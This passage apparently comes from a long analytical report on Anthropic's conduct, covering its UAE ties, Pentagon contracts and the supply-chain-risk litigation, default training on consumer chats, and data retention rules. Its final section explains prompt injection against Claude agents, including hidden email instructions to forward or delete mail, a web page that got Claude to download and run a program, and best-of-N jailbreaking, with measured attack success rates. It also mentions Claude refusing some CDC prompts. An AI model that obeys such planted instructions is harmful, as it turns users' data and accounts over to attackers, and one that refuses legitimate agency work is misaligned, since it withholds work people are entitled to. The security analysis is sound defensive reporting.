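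None of this shows that MGX uses its stake in Anthropic for surveillance. The Intercept thought the stake was probably small and its influence limited. It quoted Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who considers Abu Dhabi similar to China in its use of AI surveillance. Tokson generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports, but he sees the investment as a sign that Anthropic's talk of democracy is a cynical way to discourage regulation. That inference goes too far, because the company gave up Chinese customers at some cost. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

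The Intercept itself examined internet address records and found that both G42 and MGX had configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. This finding may matter more than the shares. The records are good evidence of an arrangement, but they don't show how many people use Claude or for what, so they are only weak evidence of misuse. The arrangement is also consistent with what Amodei told his staff, which was that selling to the region was "pure positive" provided that Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy.

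Doing business with G42 is hard to reconcile with the reasons Anthropic gave for its China ban. Anthropic said that an authoritarian government can force a company to hand over data or assist its spies, even if the staff have good intentions. G42's chair runs the UAE's intelligence services, so the government would hardly need to force the company. Anthropic can answer that the UAE is not an adversary of the United States and that its rule covers only regions it does not serve. But if G42 is a customer, Anthropic is trusting its usage policy to restrain a company chaired by an intelligence chief, while refusing to sell to other companies simply because they are majority Chinese-owned.

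## Defense and intelligence work

Anthropic also relies on its usage policy to limit what US defense and intelligence agencies do with Claude. The agencies started using the model in 2024, and Anthropic loosened its terms for them over the next two years. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

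Some critics conclude that a company founded on safety should have stayed out of defense and intelligence work. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had argued openly for giving democracies the best AI, and that it kept its limits when the government threatened it. Judging between these views requires knowing what Anthropic let the military do.

### How the terms loosened

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on June 6, 2024, applied to everyone who used its products. The same month, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company announced exceptions allowing a few carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including work to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and provide early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, disinformation and censorship.

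The usage policy also lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions in a government contract if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the company's terms, points out that the published bans may therefore not apply to a government customer, and that the clause gives the public no way to learn of exceptions.

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analytics company that mainly serves governments and militaries, to offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that Claude would find patterns in large datasets, review documents and help prepare for operations in time-sensitive situations. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that it would run on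 one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems and help officials make decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". These uses could include planning an attack, which goes beyond the intelligence analysis Anthropic had described in June.

Much of the later detail comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out a largely undisputed history. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring system can't block anything. The limits on military use are purely contractual. If an officer broke them, Anthropic would probably find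 out only if somebody told it.

The ban on domestic surveillance was still stricter on paper than some rivals' terms. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring" of individuals, which might allow any legal monitoring. At the time, Anthropic's limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it helped approve Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work.

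### The 2025 Pentagon agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build prototypes that could pay up to $200 million. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the award as worth up to $1,999,998 but also quotes the Pentagon's announcement of $200 million. The smaller number may be the amount the Pentagon had set aside so far. Even the full sum would have come to about $100 million a year, or 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that summer. The contract alone therefore gave the company little financial reason to compromise, though access to the rest of the government and its contractors was worth far more.

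The Pentagon signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. All four agreements also provided for the company and the military to share information with each other.

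Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts show a much closer relationship than selling subscriptions, but they describe what four companies might build, so they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic itself built.

Anthropic's terms for government customers changed as the relationship grew:

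| Date | Customer | What Anthropic allowed | What it forbade |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Selected government agencies | Legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis | Weapons, disinformation and censorship, among other uses |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon, through Anthropic's partners | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, among other uses | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare and some other uses |
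| February 2026 | The Pentagon, in the contract talks | Nearly every lawful use | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

Lin found that the Pentagon's terms had always included the two bans in the last row of the table. Anthropic narrowed its other restrictions over time. In 2024 the company said publicly that its ban on weapons still applied to government customers, but by February 2026 it was willing to limit that ban to autonomous weapons.

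Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section of its public policy, in force from September 15, that banned malicious attacks on computers and networks. Yet by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations. The clause on government contracts allowed this, so Anthropic did not break its own rules, but an ordinary reader of the policy would not have guessed that such operations were permitted. Anthropic announced the 2024 exceptions itself, while the fullest account of the January 2026 terms comes from evidence it filed in court.

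### Claude in military operations

Official statements confirm that the military used Claude in operations but give few details. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints an order of April 8, 2026, in which three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Anthropic's own list of uses, as summarized in AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*, includes intelligence analysis, operational planning (which can include choosing what to attack), cyber operations, and modeling and simulation.

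Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained in writing in March 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the morality of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to how it had used Claude in that case.

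Press accounts based on unnamed sources go further. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article from March, cited two people familiar with Anthropic's technology who said US forces were using it in the war against Iran. The article also reported that the Pentagon used the technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence under the $200 million program, separately from the work with Palantir. This is fairly good evidence that Claude played some part in a war, but it doesn't establish whether Claude suggested targets or whether anyone died because of its mistakes.

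### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Michael still exchanged emails and draft language until early March.

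Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what a government can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would therefore protect people less than it seemed to. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection applies to today's models and could lapse when they improve.

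The Pentagon had its own reasonable concern that commanders might have to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders suggested the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

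These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but Hegseth wanted more than that. He met Amodei and other company representatives on February 24, the day Anthropic's new RSP, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them.

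He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, although the first implied that it was a danger.

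Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He added that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

### The supply-chain designation

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported that the company had heard nothing directly from either office and planned to go to court.

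OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message that soon leaked. He also blamed Anthropic's treatment on its support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on March 3. Tannenbaum explained in *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* that it acted under two separate laws, and that the company has had to fight the designation in different courts. The first law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Pentagon's own instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. The second is a broader procurement law from 2018.

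Michael made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations and grown more hostile in the press. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

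The measures immediately hurt Anthropic's business. Defense contractors started looking for ways to stop using Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

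### Two courts and the present position

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the older law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude in their other business.

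Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond first and gone beyond the 2010 law. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, government lawyers changed their argument and said the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin was not persuaded, partly because other officials were working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy.

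The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Soon afterwards, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plan to complete the move within weeks.

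Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed.

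The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how far to trust the government's prediction of what Anthropic might do. Lin looked for evidence that the company would sabotage its own product and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority largely left it to the defense secretary to weigh such risks. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a military model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. He based this on three major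 cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Anthropic has won against both the wider boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, so contractors may use Claude in their other work and civilian agencies may buy it.

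### Whether Anthropic should have entered the market

The main argument for staying out of defense and intelligence work is Anthropic's lack of control. It sold a model whose behavior it can't fully predict to a customer it can't observe, for work in which errors can kill people. It had no technical means of enforcing its limits, and it conceded most of them in negotiations before holding firm on two. By its own account, it was also the first frontier company to put models on classified US networks, so it can't easily argue that it was only keeping up with rivals.

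Supporters of the Pentagon agree with part of this, for opposite reasons. Thayer (2026) argued in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline government business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding such questions. They have a point, because a private contract is a poor place to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. But Congress had not decided this, and the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without punishing Anthropic.

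Anthropic did not hide its reasons for taking defense work. It has said openly that it wants democracies to lead in AI, and selling to the US military is consistent with that goal. "Core Views" contained no promise to stay out of defense, so Anthropic broke no known commitment by entering the market.

Staying out would also have achieved less than critics hope. The Pentagon had agreements with three other leading developers, and OpenAI was ready with a new deal on the day Anthropic lost its place. But Anthropic's presence did not get the military to accept its two bans either, since the Pentagon responded by moving its classified work elsewhere. The company did get a public argument and a court ruling on the right to criticize the government.

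The refusal was a costly signal, although the damage so far has been smaller than Anthropic feared. Lin's injunction came within a month, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled by May. Amodei couldn't have counted on either when he refused. Hegseth had told him exactly what would happen, and Anthropic stood to lose several billion dollars, a large share of the revenue it could then expect for the year.

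### The uses Anthropic accepted

The refusal also makes it harder for Anthropic to say that it had no choice about the rest of its military work. It was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer over two uses, so it could presumably have done the same over offensive hacking or planning strikes. In the same week, it had argued in the RSP that one company can't hold back alone while its rivals go ahead, yet it held back alone on surveillance and autonomous weapons, knowing that others would take the work. The uses it allowed are therefore better evidence of its views than if it had refused nothing.

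Anthropic's views on defense and intelligence work were less restrictive than the public dispute may have suggested. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans, but its ban did not cover people in other countries. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons. Claude could help plan an attack as long as a person made the final decision.

That last distinction is sound only if the person really checks. Anthropic said Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions on its own. The same unreliability could mislead an analyst who has a few minutes to approve a target Claude picked out of thousands of images. A careful officer would catch some errors, but a hurried one might catch very few. Anthropic can't measure the difference because it has no access to the prompts, the answers or the results. The Pentagon could, by publishing how often its staff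 overruled Claude and how often they later found Claude had been wrong.

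## Training on consumer chats by default

Anthropic stores the chats of people who use Claude on personal accounts. Until August 2025, it promised not to train its models on those chats without permission. It then asked users to accept new terms on a screen where the switch allowing training was already on.

### The earlier promise

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it called privacy a core principle of its work. It said it did not train generative models on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission", and that it had not used any such data so far. Willison (2024) quoted the passage on launch day, and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) singled it out as interesting. A later copy of Anthropic's launch page for *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes the promise but not the sentence about past training. The omission may be innocent, because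 that sentence would have become false once Anthropic trained on chats from anyone who had agreed.

Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from February 19, the company could not train on ordinary chats unless the user had opted in or had sent them as feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. It could also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safety team.

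Constantinescu (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* that the promise had set Anthropic apart since Claude's launch. Its largest American rivals already appeared to train on their users' chats by default.

### What users saw in August 2025

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would use chats and coding sessions to improve Claude if users allowed it. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when used through those accounts. It did not cover businesses, governments, schools or developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

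New users would choose during signup whether to allow training on their chats, and existing users saw a pop-up window. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the window had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labeled "Help improve Claude", that was set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch accepted the new terms and allowed training, with immediate effect.

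Constantinescu described the change as letting users opt in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is more accurate, because a user who left the switch alone allowed training. Anthropic did, however, ask existing users to choose, and told them they would have to answer to keep using Claude.

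The first deadline was September 28, as the law firm Goldfarb told its clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic later moved it to October 8. In its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company listed the new date as a minor update and gave no reason for it.

If a user allowed training, Anthropic would also store their new and resumed chats for five years, instead of the 30 days that still applied to everyone else.

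The company has kept this arrangement since. In its log for 2026, it listed a separate policy on health data in January, and in July more detail about connected apps and checks of users' age or identity. In the July entry, Anthropic wrote that its products had evolved but "our commitments haven't", and named three: it does not sell users' data, Claude carries no advertising, and users can control whether their conversations improve its models. Anthropic has kept to all three, but it did not mention the older commitment it had dropped less than a year before.

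### What the switch covers

By March 2026, when Anthropic updated *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the setting covered whole conversations, the user's style preferences, and data from Claude for Chrome, a browser extension. Anthropic does not train on raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies the text into a chat. It also does not train on "incognito" chats, even if the user has allowed training. It can still use flagged conversations to train its safety team's models, whatever the user chose.

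The new terms cover old chats that users resume, and Anthropic may use a conversation in full. Adding one message to a chat from before the change therefore appears to let Anthropic train on the earlier messages too.

Users can turn the switch off at any time, and Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation in future training. Neither step changes a model already trained on the chat. Training slightly adjusts a model's billions of weights in response to each example, so the model contains no separate copy of the conversation to delete. Anthropic could in principle retrain the model without that chat, but this would be extremely expensive for a single user's request.

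Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, which should reduce the chance that a model repeats somebody's address. Context is harder to filter. A person asking about an illness may explain how they caught it, who else knows and what they fear, and these details can identify them even after the tools remove their name.

Storing data for a long time is also risky, because thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 the court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted.

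### Why the preset matters

Research on defaults in areas such as retirement saving has repeatedly found that people tend to stay with the preselected option. Some don't notice the choice or don't want to spend time on it, and others take the default as a recommendation. All of these reactions are likely when a pop-up interrupts someone who has opened Claude to get something done. Anthropic is not known to have reported how many users left the training switch on, so outsiders can't measure the effect here.

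*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that consumers rarely read privacy policies, and that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. The Stanford researchers collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including policies, linked notices and help pages. They labeled passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. Most of the documents dated from May 2025, but the researchers updated their findings on Anthropic after its August announcement.

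King and colleagues concluded that all six companies now appeared to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice inside its chatbot because its written policies did not cover the practice. Anthropic compared well in some respects. It offered a clear way to opt out, which the researchers did not find at Amazon or Meta, and it did not accept users under 18, though it didn't require proof of age. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training.

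The study is good evidence of what companies reserve the right to do, but it can't show what they do with the data or how many people change their settings. It is fairly damaging to Anthropic's brand, because in May 2025 Anthropic was the only one of the six companies whose policy required users to opt in to training, and by the autumn none of the six policies did.

### Whether Anthropic's reasons required a preset yes

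Anthropic said it wanted the data because real conversations would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the data would also help it build systems that detect scams and abuse more accurately and flag fewer harmless chats.

Both reasons are plausible, but the safety reason applies to less of the data than it might seem, because the old policy already let Anthropic train its safety systems on flagged conversations. Anthropic can fairly answer that flagged chats are a skewed sample. They leave out the abuse its filters missed and include few of the ordinary conversations that a filter must be trained not to flag. That justifies collecting a wider sample, but not obviously keeping it for five years or using it to make Claude better at programming. Anthropic could have offered one switch for safety research and another for general training.

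Neither reason required the switch to start in the "On" position. Anthropic was already making existing users answer before they could continue, so it could have shown them two equal buttons with neither selected. It would probably have received less data, and the people who volunteered might have differed from its other users, but Anthropic has not published any evidence that it would have had too little data to work with. The preset's main advantage over unselected buttons was that it also brought in chats from people who had not really decided.

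King and colleagues explain that such data have become valuable because developers have already collected most of the useful English text on the web and now pay publishers for more. Conversations with their own customers are a new source that competitors can't copy. Anthropic gained access to that source and gave up a difference between Claude and rival chatbots, but there are no published figures for the value of either.

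Anthropic announced the new rule in advance and did not apply it to old chats that users left alone, so it replaced its earlier promise openly. A user who reads the pop-up and leaves the switch on has given "explicit permission", but one who clicks "Accept" to get back to work has given something weaker, and Anthropic can't tell from its records which of these happened.

### Different terms for businesses

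On its *Claude Enterprise* page, Anthropic lists not training on customers' prompts and responses by default among the commitments "any organization should expect from a frontier AI provider", though it had withdrawn that default from individuals.

| Account | Does Anthropic train Claude on ordinary chats? | Usual storage |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, before the change | Only if the user opted in | 30 days |
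| Free, Pro or Max, with the switch on | Yes | Five years |
| Free, Pro or Max, with the switch off | No | 30 days |
| Business | Not by default | Depends on the contract and the model |

There are reasons for the difference. A bank or hospital holds other people's secrets and may have no right to share them. Anthropic also often handles business data on the customer's behalf, so the customer legally controls how it is used. But individuals also paste other people's secrets into chatbots, and a freelance programmer with a Max account may be working on a client's code.

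Anthropic gives privacy by default to businesses but not to consumers, including those who pay for Pro and Max plans. King and colleagues instead describe a two-tiered system in which paying customers get privacy by default. Businesses have bargaining power because they bring in about 80% of the company's revenue, according to PitchBook, and a large customer can refuse to sign a contract.

### The retention rule for Fable models

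Anthropic did impose one unwelcome data rule on businesses when it released two new models on June 9, 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to everyone. Companies with zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers, had to let it store both for 30 days if they wanted to use the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing agreements and offered no way to opt out. Consumers saw no difference because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

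In *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each attempt may look like a harmless failure on its own. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the stored data by default, and that it logged every access by a small group of approved reviewers, who could not alter the log.

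Anthropic lost business because of the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many companies declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified reasoning tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company if rivals did not adopt something similar. Mowshowitz noted that the prospectus also discussed the problem, and he mentioned it when explaining slower third-quarter growth.

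Rivals did not follow. In August, OpenAI promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and previewed a system for detecting misuse without its staff reading prompts. In early September, Anthropic announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses would store the data in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software would scan it for signs of serious misuse, and any warnings would go to the customer's staff. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers and would not charge for it.

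Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, observed that Anthropic had removed its "hated" policy entirely for the time being. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still lists 30 days' storage as the default for Fable 5.2, the newest version, and describes the zero-retention option as temporary.

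The original rule looks like a real safety measure, because it addressed a specific weakness in checking requests one at a time and it drove away customers. Anthropic denied that it wanted the data for training, and no evidence contradicts it. Commercial pressure better explains the retreat. For customers with zero retention, Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives, but it has given up the search across requests that it called necessary in June. It limited the exception to companies' internal applications, which reduces the risk. But it had warned that some attackers use stolen business credentials, so someone using a trustworthy company's account could still be an attacker.

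Storing the data with customers could restore most of the lost protection if the scanning works. When Anthropic announced the plan, it gave few technical details and had published no independent audit. Anthropic still took less than three months to offer businesses a way around a 30-day safety rule. Consumers who objected to the 2025 terms could turn off training, but Anthropic has not offered them zero retention.

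## Agent products released with known weaknesses

When Claude works as an agent, it carries out the steps toward a user's goal itself, such as opening web pages, editing files and sending email. Since October 2024, Anthropic has released several agent products while admitting that attackers could hijack them. Critics say the company has left ordinary customers to manage a danger that its own engineers can't remove. Anthropic responds that defenses improve through limited releases and published test results.

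### How prompt injection works

The main weakness is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent obeys the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If the user asks Claude to summarize the inbox and the attack works, Claude forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to.

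The attack is possible because the user's request, the email and the contents of any web page all reach the model as one long sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only the user, and it usually will, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Programmers can build a database that always treats a customer's name as a name, even if someone types a command into the box. No developer has managed to guarantee that a language model will never treat text in an email as a command, because the model has to interpret the email to summarize it.

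An agent is most dangerous when it can see private data, reads content from strangers and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A stranger can then email the agent instructions to find a private file and send it out. Removing either the access to private data or the ability to send data out prevents this kind of theft, though the agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files. Anthropic similarly advises users that an attack needs both outside content and the power to do something harmful.

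Each of the three is hard to remove without making the agent less useful. People who want help with email want Claude to read their private messages, including those from strangers, and to send replies.

### Computer use in 2024

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic gave developers a public beta of computer use, which let Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* named prompt injection as a concern but gave no success rate for attacks. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, quoted a blunter warning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude sometimes "will follow commands found in content even if it conflicts with the user's instructions". In model documentation quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic recommended running the tool on a separate virtual machine, limiting its access to sensitive data and the internet, and keeping a person involved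 in sensitive tasks.

Three days after the release, Willison described an attack in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a web page with instructions for Claude to download and run a program. Claude followed them, which gave the attacker control of the computer. Anthropic had already warned of this kind of attack, but the demonstration showed that it required little skill.

Anthropic defended the timing by saying it was better to meet such problems early. Its models then needed only ASL-2 safeguards under the RSP, and it wanted to introduce computer use before its models posed much more serious risks. This was a sensible reason to test early, but doing so gave it little extra time. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 seven months later, and prompt injection was still a serious problem when it released its next major agent product that summer.

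### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The extension let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser, where the user might already be logged in to email and other accounts. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* advised testers to start with sites they trusted and avoid any that involved financial, legal or medical information. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some categories of site, including financial services.

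Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an attacker posing as a security team sent an email with a request to delete messages, and Claude deleted the user's mail without checking. Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for approval much less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defenses and 11.2% of the time with them.

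These figures are less exact than they look. A rate of 23.6% matches 29 successes in 123 cases, but no whole number of successes in 123 gives 11.2%. Anthropic may have run some cases several times or left some out, and it did not publish the counts. It also reported a fall from 35.7% to zero on four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, but did not say how many cases it used. If there were only 14, 35.7% would be five successes, and a result of zero could easily occur even if the true rate were 10%.

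Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine releasing such a product without completely reliable protection. He also noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. By default, the extension asked before taking risky actions, so attacks on pilot users would probably have succeeded less often. But Anthropic also said the new rate was an improvement on computer use, which developers had been using for ten months.

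Anthropic wanted to get the attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. In November 2025 it opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan, and *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards. That figure came from a different test, in which an automated attacker tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic said that 1% was still a "meaningful risk" and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

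On that test, Anthropic had done what it said it would do before expanding access. In 2026, it made the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, generally available on all paid plans and tested old and new models against stronger attacks from professional security testers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, even with the best safeguards of November 2025. Attackers may not have known these techniques at the time, but the extension was much easier to hijack than suggested by the 1% figure Anthropic gave when it expanded access.

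Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes one such hijacking, in which Zenity's researchers used instructions hidden in an email to take over a user's accounts on several platforms. The company, which sells security for AI agents, had already warned of the risks when the extension came out.

### What a 1% success rate means

Even a low success rate gives a persistent attacker a good chance. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

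Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who rewords a failed trick will often fail again for the same reason, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Successes therefore tend to cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula predicts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that one very strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would have been about 38% and more than 99%.

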